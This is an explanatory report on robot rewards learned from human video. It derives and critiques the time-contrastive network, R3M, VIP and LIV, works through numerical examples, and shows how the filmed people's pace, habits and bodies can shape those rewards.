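# Robot rewards learned from human video, and the human behavior they carry

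## What is a reward learned from human video, and whose behavior could it contain?

A reward learned from human video is a numerical score of how well a robot is doing at a task. Researchers obtain it by training a neural network on videos of people instead of writing a formula. Rewards are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and shifts toward the actions that bring higher rewards. The videos show people cooking, tidying and pouring drinks, and most of those people had no robot in mind.

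### Why film people at all?

The simplest reward for a robot arm that has to open a microwave is 1 once the door is open and 0 until then. This is called a sparse reward. It is nearly useless at the start, because a robot making random movements almost never opens the door and so has no successes to learn from. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) tested a sparse reward on twelve simulated kitchen tasks. The robot solved none of them, and it made no progress even when the learning algorithm received the exact state of the simulation instead of camera images.

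A dense reward gives a number at every step, such as a little for reaching toward the handle, more for gripping it, and more again for each degree the door swings. Somebody has to write these rules. The hand-made version for the same simulated kitchen, as Ma and colleagues describe it, adds up four weighted terms: how far the object is from its target position, how far the robot is from its own target position, a bonus for approaching the object, and a bonus for nearly finishing. The result is highly tuned, and it needs measurements, such as the angle of the door, that a simulator can supply at any moment but a real kitchen cannot. Some tasks are even harder to specify. *Time-Contrastive Networks* (Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of pouring, where a full description would have to cover whether the hand touches the container, how far the container tilts, how much liquid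 has reached the cup, and how viscous the liquid is.

A reward can be learned from video of people instead of written by hand. A head-mounted camera is enough to record people, whereas recording robots takes hardware, an operator to steer the arm, and a person to reset the scene after every attempt. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation in the Era of Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what robots can learn from such footage, lists one collection, Ego4D, at 3,700 hours of daily activities.

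The footage lacks nearly everything a reinforcement learner normally needs. A clip shows a hand on the microwave handle and, a second later, an open door. It contains no motor commands, nobody has scored its frames, and the pictures alone are not enough to determine how hard the hand pulled. The footage does give the order of the frames and the number of frames between any two, and the last frame shows the finished job. The methods that follow build a reward from this information.

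### The terms, with a microwave door

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the robot's next action from what it currently sees. For example, part of a policy might be "if the gripper is around the handle, pull." The robot receives a reward r after each action and learns to maximize the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting less. This sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1.

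A *value function* scores a situation by the discounted sum of rewards expected from there onward, assuming a given way of acting. If the robot receives −1 for every step on which the door is not yet open, and 0 once it is, the value of a situation is minus the discounted number of steps left. With γ at 0.98, a situation fifty steps from an open door is worth about −32 and one a hundred steps away about −43, so discounting shrinks the differences in value between situations far from the goal.

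A *goal-conditioned* value function takes the goal as a second input. In value-implicit pre-training (VIP), the goal is a picture. The same function can score progress toward opening a microwave when given a picture of it with its door open, and progress toward closing a cabinet when given a picture of it closed. Ma and colleagues train VIP with the reward of −1 until the goal and 0 at the goal because it needs no engineering for the individual task.

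An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, assigns to an image. Sermanet and colleagues use 32 numbers per image in their robot experiments. Two images then have a distance between them, just as two points on a map do. VIP takes the value of the current image o for the goal image g to be minus that distance:

V(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where φ stands for the encoder. An image of the door ajar should lie closer to the goal image than an image of the door shut.

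The last term is the *potential-based reward*, which equals the change in such a score from one step to the next. If a pull on the handle reduces the embedding distance from 6.0 to 5.7, the robot receives a reward of 0.3. If the door swings back and the distance returns to 6.0, it receives a reward of −0.3. This reward is dense, and it doesn't require anyone to define what a handle is.

### Three ways in for the person on film

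The definition of value includes the clause "assuming some way of acting from then on", which is easy to overlook. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of learned rewards, that a value defined as an expected return depends on the policy that continues the execution. A change of policy therefore changes the value, even when the scene is the same.

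The *behavior policy* is the policy that produced the data. For human footage, it is whatever the filmed people tended to do in each situation. Nobody chose it or wrote it down. The behavior value of a situation is how well things go if one continues as the filmed people did, while the optimal value is how well they go if one continues in the best possible way.

Two papers by much the same team describe VIP in language that fits either reading. The original paper, by Ma and colleagues, credits VIP's training with extracting a "human notion of task-progress". A year later, *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a successor method, states that VIP learns the optimal goal-conditioned value function. The two descriptions are easy to reconcile only where people already do the task about as well as it can be done, which is plausible for opening a microwave but much less so for clearing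 a table while talking to somebody.

If the behavior policy does get into the reward, it has three obvious routes.

A person's pace enters the reward most directly. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning from Egocentric Human Video*, point out that people on film hesitate, do two things at once and break off one job to start another. If a frame's value falls with its distance in frames from the end of the clip, every such interruption lowers the value of all the frames before it. At thirty frames a second, someone who rests a hand on the microwave handle for four seconds to answer a question adds 120 frames to the apparent distance between "standing in front of the microwave" and "door open", even though the door is no harder to open.

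The second route is habit, including the habits of whoever decides what to film. People approach a microwave from the front and put down what they are carrying before they open it. The clips in the datasets also mostly show success, so a hand drawing back from a microwave on film has nearly always just opened it. Verghese and Atkeson's robot missed the handle, pulled back anyway, and received some reward from VIP even though the microwave never moved. They suspect the success-only footage, but they also blame the visual difference between human and robot videos, and a single failed episode is not enough to separate the two explanations.

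The third route is the human body. A human hand differs from a two-fingered gripper in reach, speed and grips, and a head-worn camera records the scene from a different angle than a camera on a tripod. Robotics researchers call these differences the embodiment gap. The number of frames to the goal in a human video reflects how long a human arm takes. Turning a stiff knob may take a person half a second and a robot half a minute, while holding a heavy pot perfectly level for five minutes is hard only for the person.

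A reward learned from human video may describe the task, the people in the video, or partly both. Suppose two images show a door open equally far. A reward that describes the task gives them the same score. If the score depends on whether images like the first usually came from brisk people and images like the second from people who were about to wander off, the reward is, to that extent, a description of people.

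A reward that describes human behavior can be useful. People ease a door open instead of yanking it and keep their sleeves out of their food, and a reward that carried over such habits would contain something few engineers would think to write down. Ma and colleagues count resemblance to human judgment as a merit, and report that VIP's rewards correlated highly with the hand-tuned ones for 8 of their 12 simulated tasks, from at least one camera position. But the footage that shows the gentle pull also shows a pause at the handle, and because the reward is a single number per step, there is no way to keep the pull and discard the pause.

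### From one pouring video to general reward models

For this report, the line of work begins with the time-contrastive network (TCN) that Sermanet and colleagues published in 2017. They trained an encoder on videos of a task to place different views of the same moment close together and frames from slightly different times farther apart. A robot then earned reward for keeping its encoded camera images close to those from a single video of a human doing the task. They used this reward to teach a real robot to pour and a simulated one to move plates in and out of a dish rack. Each task needed its own encoder, but the human influence was easy to locate because one identifiable demonstrator set the target.

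In 2022, VIP learned from video of many people instead of relying on a demonstrator. Ma and colleagues trained one encoder on a subset of Ego4D, froze it, and used it on robot tasks it had never seen. A goal image took the place of a demonstration, so the user had to be able to photograph the goal. In 2023, LIV (language-image value learning) let the user specify the goal with a sentence or an image. Ma and colleagues trained it on EPIC-KITCHENS, which has about 90,000 captioned clips of people in their kitchens. They designed the training procedure so that it could also be used later to adapt the encoder to a small amount of data from the robot's own surroundings.

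The field's focus has since shifted. Liang and colleagues sort 114 reward models into families by the question each is designed to answer, and VIP and LIV belong to just one family, which measures progress by distance to the goal. Many recent models start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots, including failed attempts. *RoboReward* (2026), a typical example, tested 22 vision-language models on grading finished robot attempts from 1 to 5. Its specialized model missed the correct grade by 0.665 on average, against 0.691 for the small version of GPT-5 and 0.906 for a Google model trained on robotics data, so its advantage over a good general model was small.

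Newer reward models have replaced the old encoders but still use time as a training signal. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes a system with separate outputs for progress, for comparing two moments and for completion, and its progress scores are still checked against labels derived from time. The special training improved those scores but barely changed the system's accuracy at judging whether a task was finished, which went from 69.23% to 69.38%. The model may already have been good at recognizing finished tasks before that training.

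Liang and colleagues tested this directly. They note that reward models are usually tested by checking whether later frames of a successful demonstration score higher than earlier ones, which any score that rises with time would pass. So they labeled 1,117 videos of real robots with the true state of the task at each moment, and ran 27 evaluators on them. The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out good recordings. Moment by moment, however, the scores tracked how far along the execution was more closely than the state of the task, and when elapsed time and task state diverged, most models' scores followed time. The evaluators come from every family and many never relied on human footage, so the result doesn't settle whether VIP or LIV in particular has this problem. But it makes it unlikely that confusing time with progress was limited to the early encoders.

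Human video is still heavily used, but Wang and colleagues list reward learning as only one of its uses, along with converting hand movements into robot movements, pretraining a robot's vision, and learning to predict what happens next. Researchers also disagree about which part of the footage a reward should draw on. Verghese and Atkeson dropped frame counts and instead reward the robot when objects move as a model trained on human clips predicts. In their three real-robot tasks, practice with VIP's reward made the robot worse, while practice with theirs improved it. However, they trained a separate model for each task, whereas VIP is a single general model. Wang and colleagues caution that the success of newer general reward models in refining and monitoring robots does not show that feedback learned from human video would bring the same benefits.

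## How does a time-contrastive network turn a human demonstration into a reward?

The time-contrastive network (TCN) used human video first to train its encoder and then as the demonstration the robot had to match. The demonstration had the more direct influence, because the reward compared the robot with the person frame by frame.

### Two cameras on the same moment

Sermanet and colleagues used two smartphones to film people pouring liquids. One phone recorded from the pourer's point of view, a second person moved the other phone around freely, and an app kept the two recordings synchronized.

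Training works on three images at a time. The *anchor* is a frame from one phone. The *positive* is the frame that the other phone captured at the same instant, and the *negative* is a frame from a nearby moment of the same pour. Training adjusts the encoder f toward satisfying

‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + m < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

The squared distance to the negative must exceed the squared distance to the positive by at least the margin m, which Sermanet and colleagues set to 0.2. The triplet loss is the amount by which the difference falls short of that margin. If the squared distance is 0.05 to the positive and 0.15 to the negative, the loss is 0.05 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.10, so the next adjustment moves the positive closer or the negative farther away. If the positive stays at 0.05, the loss is zero once the negative reaches 0.25, and the triplet has no further effect.

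The method depends on which images go into the triplet. Two frames from neighboring moments of a pour look nearly identical, with the same table, cup and sleeve, while two views of the same instant can look very different. An encoder that relied on the background would therefore wrongly match the neighboring frames and separate the two views. The features that agree across the two phones but change from moment to moment include the pose of the hand, the tilt of the container and the level of the liquid, and nobody has to label them.

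The condition doesn't account for progress through the task, though. It requires the same margin for a negative three seconds from the anchor as for one half a second away, whether the negative comes before or after the anchor. Training therefore doesn't force the distance to the final frame to shrink steadily as the task advances. In their paper on VIP, Ma and colleagues illustrated this by training a single-camera time-contrastive encoder on demonstrations of one task and plotting each frame's distance to the last one. The curve had many local minima, where a robot trying to reduce the distance could get stuck. This was a toy example in a paper in which they argued for a rival method, but the result is consistent with the loss, which doesn't require steady progress.

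### With one camera

Ordinary video has only one view, so Sermanet and colleagues also tried a single-view version. The positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative is a frame more than 0.4 seconds away. The margin condition stays the same.

This makes the matching much easier to satisfy without learning anything useful. The anchor and the positive now share a background, a camera angle and lighting, so the encoder gets no practice at ignoring them. The person's speed also matters more. If somebody tips a cup very quickly, two frames 0.2 seconds apart may show different stages of the pour, and the loss still pulls them together. If somebody stands still for a second, the loss pushes apart frames that show the same thing. (A pause causes that second problem with two cameras as well.)

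### The demonstrator's timetable

After training, the encoder stays fixed and a person demonstrates the task once on video. Let v_t be the embedding of frame t of that video, and w_t the embedding of the robot's camera image at step t. The reward at step t is

R(v_t, w_t) = −α‖w_t − v_t‖² − β√(γ + ‖w_t − v_t‖²)

α and β are weights that Sermanet and colleagues chose by experiment, and γ is a small constant, not the discount factor. The squared term dominates when the robot is far from the demonstration and produces large corrections early in learning. Close to the target, it becomes too flat to be useful, because reducing the distance from 0.02 to 0.01 changes the square by only 0.0003. The square-root term behaves almost like the distance itself, so it changes by about 0.01 and keeps rewarding small improvements.

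Both embeddings have the same time subscript, so the reward compares the robot's tenth frame with the person's tenth frame, whatever each is doing by then. The robot is therefore rewarded for matching the person's timing as well as the sequence of situations that leads to a full cup.

A robot can lose reward for finishing the task faster than the person did. In a simplified example, the embedding is a single number for progress, from 0 at the start to 1 when the task is complete. The person works steadily for ten frames, so progress at frame t is t/10. The robot works twice as fast, finishes at frame five, and waits. Its lead over the person grows from 0.1 at frame one to 0.5 at frame five, then shrinks to 0 at frame ten. The squared gaps, which reduce the reward, are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0, which add up to 0.85.

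Other robots make the problem clearer:

| Robot | Progress at frame ten | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the person's pace | 1.0 | 0 |
| Keeps pace to the halfway point, then stops for good | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Works twice as fast, then waits | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Works at half the person's speed | 0.5 | 0.96 |

The robot that stops halfway scores better than the one that finishes early. This holds whether or not the gaps in progress are squared, as long as the penalty grows with the gap, because the faster robot has every gap that the stopped robot has, and has four of them twice.

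Humans and robots rarely do a task at the same pace. In *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 63,830 pairs of videos in which a person and a robot do the same task. The robot was slower in 90.1% of the pairs and typically took 2.12 times as long. Stretching the human clip to the robot's length would not align their actions, because on average the action began 31.7% of the way through the human video but only 2.6% of the way through the robot video. In one pair that the researchers recorded themselves, the person starts reaching for a carrot 39% of the way through the clip, while the robot starts in its first frame.

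A difference in timing can ruin this kind of reward even when the demonstrator and learner have identical bodies. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a simulated robot arm as both demonstrator and learner on ten tasks. They left the first fifth of each demonstration at normal speed and sped up the rest by five to ten times. One of the rewards they tested compares each of the learner's frames only with demonstration frames from around the same time step. Robots trained on it earned an average of 0.11 of the demonstrator's return, which counts the time spent in a successful state. In the door-opening task, the demonstration was sped up after the arm had latched onto the handle, but the learner spread its time evenly over the frames and ran out of steps before the door was open. Huey and colleagues did not test TCN's own formula,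 but it is stricter than the reward that failed because it compares each frame only with the demonstration frame at the same time step.

Their replacement keeps the order of the demonstration and drops the clock. At each step it estimates how well the robot has covered the first j frames of the demonstration in sequence:

C(t, j) = max[ C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) · P(t, j) ]

P(t, j) is close to 1 when the robot's current image resembles demonstration frame j and falls toward 0 as the distance between their embeddings grows. Because the scores are multiplied, skipping a stage lowers the scores for later stages. A robot that matched the first frame at 0.9 and the second at only 0.1 can score no more than 0.09 on the third, even with a perfect match. The maximum preserves whatever the robot has already covered, so the robot isn't penalized for arriving early. The reward is the coverage of all the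 earlier frames multiplied by the match to the last one, so a robot that finishes sooner collects it for longer. The average return rose to 0.50. However, the reward still depends on the person's order of work, and a robot that could do the steps just as well in another order would lose reward.

A more drastic remedy is to stop matching the clip frame by frame. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, called the time index a "constraining limitation" for tasks that different agents do at different speeds or in no fixed order. Their example is putting five pens in a cup, which a person does in one scoop and a two-fingered gripper does one pen at a time. They rewarded the robot for being close to the average embedding of the final frames from many demonstrations, so the reward didn't depend on the time index.

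That reward works only if distance to the end reflects progress, so they also changed the training. The new method takes a frame from one video, finds its closest match in a second video, and then finds that match's closest frame in the first. The loss is the squared number of frames between the starting frame and the frame this process returns. Matching stages can therefore have matching embeddings even if two people work at different speeds.

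### Pouring beads with a real arm

TCN's main test on a real robot used a seven-jointed industrial arm and a cup of orange beads. Sermanet and colleagues trained the encoder on about 20 minutes of video each of people pouring, people handling cups in other ways, and robot arms. The cup-handling video included people tipping cups over and spilling their contents, so the training covered some of the mistakes a beginner makes. The target was a single video of a person pouring liquid, filmed from a different viewpoint than the robot's.

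The arm began with random movements, and the learning algorithm updated the policy after each round of ten attempts. After each attempt, the researchers weighed the beads in the receiving cup, which could hold at most 189 grams. In the early rounds the arm missed the cup and spilled a lot. After ten rounds, or 100 attempts, it consistently poured most of the beads. A simulated arm learned to move plates between dish racks in the same number of attempts. But the demonstrator for that task had used virtual reality to steer a free-floating gripper, so no human hand appeared in the target.

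The weight of the beads is good evidence because it measures the task directly and is not part of the reward. It shows that matching one person's video was enough to teach a robot to pour. The experiment did not vary the demonstrator's speed, so it provides little evidence about the drawbacks of holding the robot to the video's timetable. The setup also suited a timetable because the policy used a separate simple controller for each time step.

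The choice of demonstrator seemed to matter. When Sermanet and colleagues replaced the target with another human video, the arm needed 20 rounds instead of 10. Two videos are too few to tell whether the cause was pace, camera angle or something else in the picture.

Sermanet and colleagues trained the single-camera version on the same footage, but the robot never learned to pour with its reward. A separate test of how well encoders align videos suggests why. Sermanet's team trained encoders on 11 minutes of human pouring, then matched each frame of one test video to the closest frame in another. People had marked when the hand touched the container and when the liquid started and stopped flowing, so the researchers could work out the correct match. The alignment error is the distance between the matched frame and the correct one, as a share of the video segment's length.

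| Encoder | Alignment error | Error in recognizing five features of the pour |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| Single-view TCN | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| Multi-view TCN | 18.8% | 21.4% |

The single-view encoder was nearly as good as the multi-view encoder at recognizing features such as whether a hand was on the container or liquid was flowing. But it did little better than chance at finding the same point in another person's pour. TCN's reward depends on that ability because it compares the robot with a human filmed from a different angle. Alignment error cannot fully explain why the single-view encoder failed to teach the robot. Another single-view method, which learned by judging whether frames were in the right order, had an alignment error of 22.8% and also failed.

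The failure of single-view TCN still matters because the large collections of everyday human activity were filmed mostly with one head-mounted camera, so later encoders could not use the second view that had made TCN work. But those encoders had thousands of hours of video from many homes, and that variety may teach an encoder to ignore backgrounds and camera angles, which an hour of pouring could not. The failure is therefore a reason for caution about single-view time-contrastive training, but it does not show that later encoders fail too.

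### R3M takes the idea to thousands of hours

In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) applied time-contrastive learning to Ego4D, whose videos come from more than 70 locations worldwide. They wanted one encoder that a robot could use for any task.

R3M's training takes three frames from a clip in their original order, i, then j, then k, along with a frame from another clip. If d is the distance between two embeddings, the time-contrastive part of the loss is

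−log [ e^(−d(i,j)) / ( e^(−d(i,j)) + e^(−d(i,k)) + e^(−d(i,other)) ) ]

The loss is small when frame i is closer to frame j than to frame k or the frame from the other clip. If the distances from i to these three frames are 1, 2 and 3, the loss is about 0.41. Swapping the distances to j and k raises it to about 1.41. The loss now depends on which of two later frames came sooner, rather than on a fixed window of 0.2 seconds.

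That makes the loss less sensitive to speed, but it still treats pictures that are close in time as close in meaning. Suppose a clip shows a fridge closed, then open, then closed again. The loss falls as the network places the first picture closer to the open fridge than to the later picture of the closed fridge. How common such clips are depends on what people do in their kitchens.

The second part of the loss uses the captions that come with Ego4D. A small network takes the first frame of a clip, a later frame and a caption such as "putting the apple on the plate", and scores how fully the change between the frames completes the description. Training raises the score for later frames over earlier ones, so this part also learns from the order of frames in human video. Training also raises the score for the clip that matches the caption over clips of something else. Finally, R3M adds small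 penalties on the size of the embedding to favor embeddings in which most numbers are near zero. Each penalty has a weight of 0.00001, compared with 1 for the two main parts.

Nair and colleagues tested R3M as the vision system for robots learning to imitate recorded actions. The robots succeeded about 62% of the time across twelve simulated tasks. In a real apartment, with 20 demonstrations per task, success averaged 56% over five tasks with R3M and 24% with CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on captioned images.

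It is hard to say how much time-contrastive learning contributed to R3M's results. The R3M paper reports tests that removed the captions, the penalty and the random cropping of images one at a time, but none that removed the time-contrastive part. Removing the captions hurt most, lowering the simulated average to 53.2%. Without them, R3M scored 47.2% on the kitchen tasks and 45.6% on tasks with a robotic hand. An encoder that learned from the same Ego4D frames without using their order scored 42.0% on the kitchen tasks and 54.9% on the hand tasks. Using time order may therefore have helped in the kitchen, but there is no sign of a general advantage.

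Zhang and colleagues later tested whether R3M places humans and robots at the same stage of a task near each other, a property TCN's reward relied on. They took 100 frames from human videos and found the nearest robot frame for each. The stages matched in 14 cases when the robot frames came from an existing dataset, and in 36 when they came from the team's own recordings. With an encoder trained only on still images, the stages matched in 15 and 42 cases. R3M's training on human video therefore showed no benefit in this test, although the two networks also differ in design.

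They then adapted R3M with paired human and robot videos. Their method lets a frame match one at a different point in the other video. It still uses timing as a hint, penalizing matches that run backward and giving larger penalties to matches that are far apart in relative time. The correct matches rose to 43 and 61.

Nair and colleagues left using R3M as a reward to future work. Ma and colleagues tried it the same year, with distance to a goal image as the reward, and it did worse than VIP.

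## How do VIP and LIV learn values from videos that record no actions?

Value-implicit pre-training (VIP) directly trains the distance from a frame to the end of a task as a value function. A time-contrastive network learns which frames belong near each other, but its training doesn't make that distance shrink steadily as the task progresses. To derive VIP, Ma and colleagues started with a standard reinforcement-learning problem about the person on film and rearranged it so that it used only images.

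### A policy for the person on film

Imagine a policy π for a human body, which picks a human action after looking at the current image and a goal image. The problem is to find the policy that maximizes

E[ Σ γᵗ r(oₜ; g) ] − KL( d^π ‖ d^data )

The sum is the usual discounted reward for reaching the goal g. The other part is a penalty for acting differently from the people in the footage. Here d^π is the share of time the policy spends on each combination of image and action, with later moments counting less, and d^data is the same share for the filmed people. The KL divergence is the logarithm of d^π/d^data, averaged over the policy's own behavior. The penalty is zero if the policy behaves exactly like the filmed people. If it does only half of the things they do, each twice as often, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. If it does anything that nobody in the footage did, the penalty is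 infinite.

Researchers often add such a penalty in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recordings and cannot try actions itself. The recordings don't show what follows an action nobody took, so it is safer to stay near the actions people did take.

Nobody can solve the problem in this form because the footage records no actions. Ma and colleagues put a placeholder between each pair of consecutive frames for whatever the person did. This makes the penalty formally well defined, but the action itself is still unknown, and so is whether to describe it by muscle forces, joint angles or something else.

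### How the actions drop out

Many optimization problems have a second version, called the dual, with different unknowns and the same best score. In the original problem, the unknowns are the shares of time a policy spends in each situation. The time spent in a situation must equal the times the policy starts there plus the discounted times it arrives from somewhere else. The dual attaches a number V(o; g) to this rule for every situation o. V represents how valuable it is to be in that situation, so it acts as a value function.

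Given a set of prices, every recorded step from a frame o to the next frame o′ has a net gain:

r(o, g) + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g)

A step's net gain is its reward, plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. The best policy under the KL penalty then weights each step in the footage by e raised to its net gain, and the policy's score is the logarithm of the average of those weights.

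Suppose the footage contains two equally common kinds of step, with net gains of 1 and 0. The best policy would take only the steps with a gain of 1 if there were no penalty, but with the penalty it takes them 73% of the time. Its average gain is then 0.73 and its penalty is 0.11. The difference, 0.62, is the logarithm of the average of e¹ and e⁰.

Putting this back into the problem gives the dual, for a goal g, as Ma and colleagues state it:

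max over φ, min over V of  (1 − γ) E[ V(o₀; g) ] + log E[ exp( r(o, g) + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g) ) ]

where o₀ is the first frame of a clip and φ is the encoder, through which V sees every image. The whole expression is then averaged over goals. It needs first frames, goal frames and pairs of consecutive frames, and a video supplies all of them.

The actions drop out of the formula only because Ma and colleagues assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The frame that followed an action is then the only one that could have. Without this assumption, the formula would need the average over everything that could have followed, and that average depends on the action. Real footage departs from the assumption in small ways. For example, two jars can look identical while only one has a stuck lid, so the same twist opens one and not the other.

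### Counting frames, then measuring distance

The dual works with any reward. Ma and colleagues chose the one from the microwave example, which is −1 at each frame before the goal and 0 at the goal. A frame's value is then minus the discounted number of frames left until the goal. With VIP's discount of 0.98, the lowest possible value is −50, for a frame from which the goal is never reached.

Solving the dual as written would take one network for the encoder and another for V, trained against each other. VIP drops the second network and sets

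V(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

This makes the method very simple, but a distance is the same in both directions, so the value of a closed microwave when the goal is an open one must equal the value of an open microwave when the goal is a closed one. That is about right for a door but badly wrong for an egg, because a clip of someone cracking an egg also teaches the encoder that a cracked egg is a few frames from being whole. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Value Implicit Pretraining does not learn representations suitable for Reinforcement Learning* that real tasks often break this symmetry.

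### The loss and its signs

With V tied to the encoder, Ma and colleagues treat the best V as already found and keep only the maximization over φ. They flip the sign to get a loss to minimize. They also use Jensen's inequality, a standard bound on averages, to move a minus sign inside the exponential, because this made training more stable. Let D(o) stand for the distance ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ between a frame and the goal. The loss in their pseudocode is

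L = (1 − γ) E[ D(o₀) ] + log E[ exp( 1 + γD(o′) − D(o) ) ]

The LIV paper restates VIP's loss with the same signs. In the main text of the VIP paper, however, both the loss and the algorithm summary have the signs of the two distances inside the exponential reversed, as 1 + D(o) − γD(o′).

The pseudocode almost certainly has the intended signs, because they follow from the derivation and the printed signs would produce an encoder that gives a robot the same score for every image. With the printed signs, moving the earlier frame of a pair farther from the goal raises the loss, while moving the later frame farther away lowers it by only 0.98 times as much. Shrinking all the distances therefore reduces the loss, which is lowest when the encoder maps every frame to the same point as the goal.

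The finished encoder turns an image into 1,024 numbers. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.transforms.vip* loads the released VIP network for use in reinforcement learning. It computes the reward as how much the distance to the goal image falls from one step to the next, which fits an encoder that gives frames near the goal small distances.

### A five-frame clip

Training draws a start frame from a clip, a later frame as the goal, and one pair of neighboring frames between them. In a five-frame clip of someone opening a microwave, for example, it might draw frame 1 as the start, frame 5 as the goal, and frames 2 and 3 as the pair.

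| Frame | What it shows | Distance to frame 5 early in training | Discounted frames to frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand approaching | 2.0 | 3.88 |
| 2 | Hand on the handle | 1.5 | 2.94 |
| 3 | Door ajar | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 4 | Door half open | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Door open | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, the encoder wrongly places frame 3, where the door is ajar, farther from the goal than frame 2, where it is closed. The loss term for the starting frame is 0.02 × 2.0 = 0.04. The exponent for the pair is 1 + 0.98 × 1.8 − 1.5 = 1.26. With only this clip, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the loss is the sum of these two values, about 1.30.

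The start term pulls frame 1 toward frame 5, and no other term keeps the start and end of a task close together. The pair term pushes frame 2 away from the goal and pulls frame 3 toward it, until frame 2 is farther from the goal than frame 3 by about one frame's worth of distance. With the discounted counts in the last column, the exponent is 1 + 0.98 × 1.98 − 2.94 = 0, and the loss falls to 0.08.

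Doubling every distance in that last column would lower the loss to about −0.84, because the start term would grow only from 0.08 to 0.16 while the exponent would fall from 0 to −1. The loss can keep falling this way because training never draws the goal frame as the earlier frame of a pair, so no term in the loss stops the count at the goal. Ma and colleagues describe the value as the discounted number of steps to the goal, but the loss fixes the shape of that count much better than its scale. VIP's settings include two weight penalties of 0.001 each, which presumably help keep the distances from growing. The scale doesn't affect which of two images counts as closer to the goal.

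On the next draw, the same clip may supply frame 2 as the start and frame 4 as the goal, so the goal becomes "door half open". Five frames give ten combinations of start and goal, and a clip of 60 frames gives 1,770. Ma and colleagues consider this an easy way to get more training data. It also means that in VIP any later frame can be a goal, whether or not the person was trying to bring it about.

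A real batch has 32 clips, and the average inside the logarithm runs over the pairs from all of them. Pairs with large exponents dominate this average. If one pair has an exponent of 1.26 and another has 0, the first accounts for 78% of their combined correction. Training therefore concentrates on the places where distance fails to fall, which is a large part of why the resulting curves are smooth.

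Each clip also comes with three extra pairs of neighboring frames from other videos. Suppose one pair shows someone stirring soup, and both frames are at distance 2 from the open microwave. The exponent is 1 + 0.98 × 2 − 2 = 0.96. If the two distances stay equal, it reaches 0 only at 50, which is the discounted count of steps to a goal that is never reached. The loss thus places the soup as far from the open microwave as if stirring could never lead to it, although the same person may well use the microwave two minutes later.

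### The footage behind VIP

Ma and colleagues used the R3M team's version of Ego4D, which cuts the long recordings into clips of 10 to 150 frames. This version contains about 72,000 clips and 4.3 million frames. The network is a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition design, and most of its settings copy R3M's. Training applies the same random crop to every frame in a clip, so differences between frames come from the scene and the camera rather than the crop.

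Cutting the recordings into clips limits what VIP can learn about long tasks, because a value can link two frames only if both are in the same clip. If someone opens a microwave, puts in a bowl, waits and takes it out again, the task will probably be split across several clips. VIP then uses most frames from one clip only as possible extra pairs for another.

VIP uses the same footage and network design as R3M, so differences between the two encoders come mainly from the training objective. However, R3M was also trained on captions, unlike VIP.

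### How this differs from time-contrastive learning

Ma and colleagues rewrite VIP's loss as a time-contrastive loss with the goal frame as the anchor. This loss pulls the first frame of the clip toward the goal frame, even though it is the farthest from the goal in time.

The frames in between replace the negatives, and no rule pushes all of them away from the goal. The pair term pushes a frame away from the goal when it is the earlier of the two and pulls it toward the goal when it is the later. A frame's distance from the goal therefore depends on the next frame's distance, and so on up to the goal. This gives every frame its own distance, whereas TCN had a single margin for all negatives.

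Ma and colleagues call this implicit repulsion and prove a version of it. If the negative distance exactly equals the optimal value, the distance to the goal falls at every step along the shortest route. The proof covers only shortest routes, so they extend it to human videos by assuming the filmed behavior is near-optimal. It is a separate question whether the result is then an optimal value or a record of what people do.

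VIP's distance curves are smoother in practice. Ma and colleagues counted the steps at which distance to the final frame rose instead of falling, on Ego4D and on their own robot recordings, and found far fewer with VIP than with the other encoders they tried. This is good evidence that the pair term smooths the curves, but weaker evidence that the distance measures progress, since a distance that tracked only elapsed time would also fall steadily.

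### Does the derivation hold up?

Sikchi and colleagues argue that it doesn't. They raise several objections, of unequal weight.

Sikchi and colleagues say that VIP arrives at the wrong formula because it ignores the constraint that the shares of time in the original problem cannot be negative. Ignoring it would be serious for some penalties, but it hardly matters for the KL penalty that VIP uses, because the solution weights each recorded step by an exponential, which is never negative.

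The objection to setting V equal to minus the distance is much stronger. In the dual, V is chosen to minimize the expression and the encoder is chosen to maximize it. Once V is defined as a distance between embeddings, choosing the encoder also chooses V, so V can no longer be chosen separately to minimize the expression. VIP keeps the maximization. Sikchi and colleagues propose a method called DERAIL that derives the dual before introducing the encoder and keeps the minimization, and they observe that the result is almost the opposite of VIP's.

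The finished loss shows the reversal. If you replace V with D in the dual expression that is minimized over V, and change the reward from −1 to +1 for every frame before the goal, you get exactly the loss in VIP's pseudocode. Taken literally, D is therefore the value for a person who gains a point for every frame in which they haven't reached the goal, while still behaving much like the people in the footage.

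The reversal matters when the footage contains both quick and slow ways out of the same situation. A single clip shows only one route from its start to its end, so D still counts the frames between the two, because the slowest route is also the quickest.

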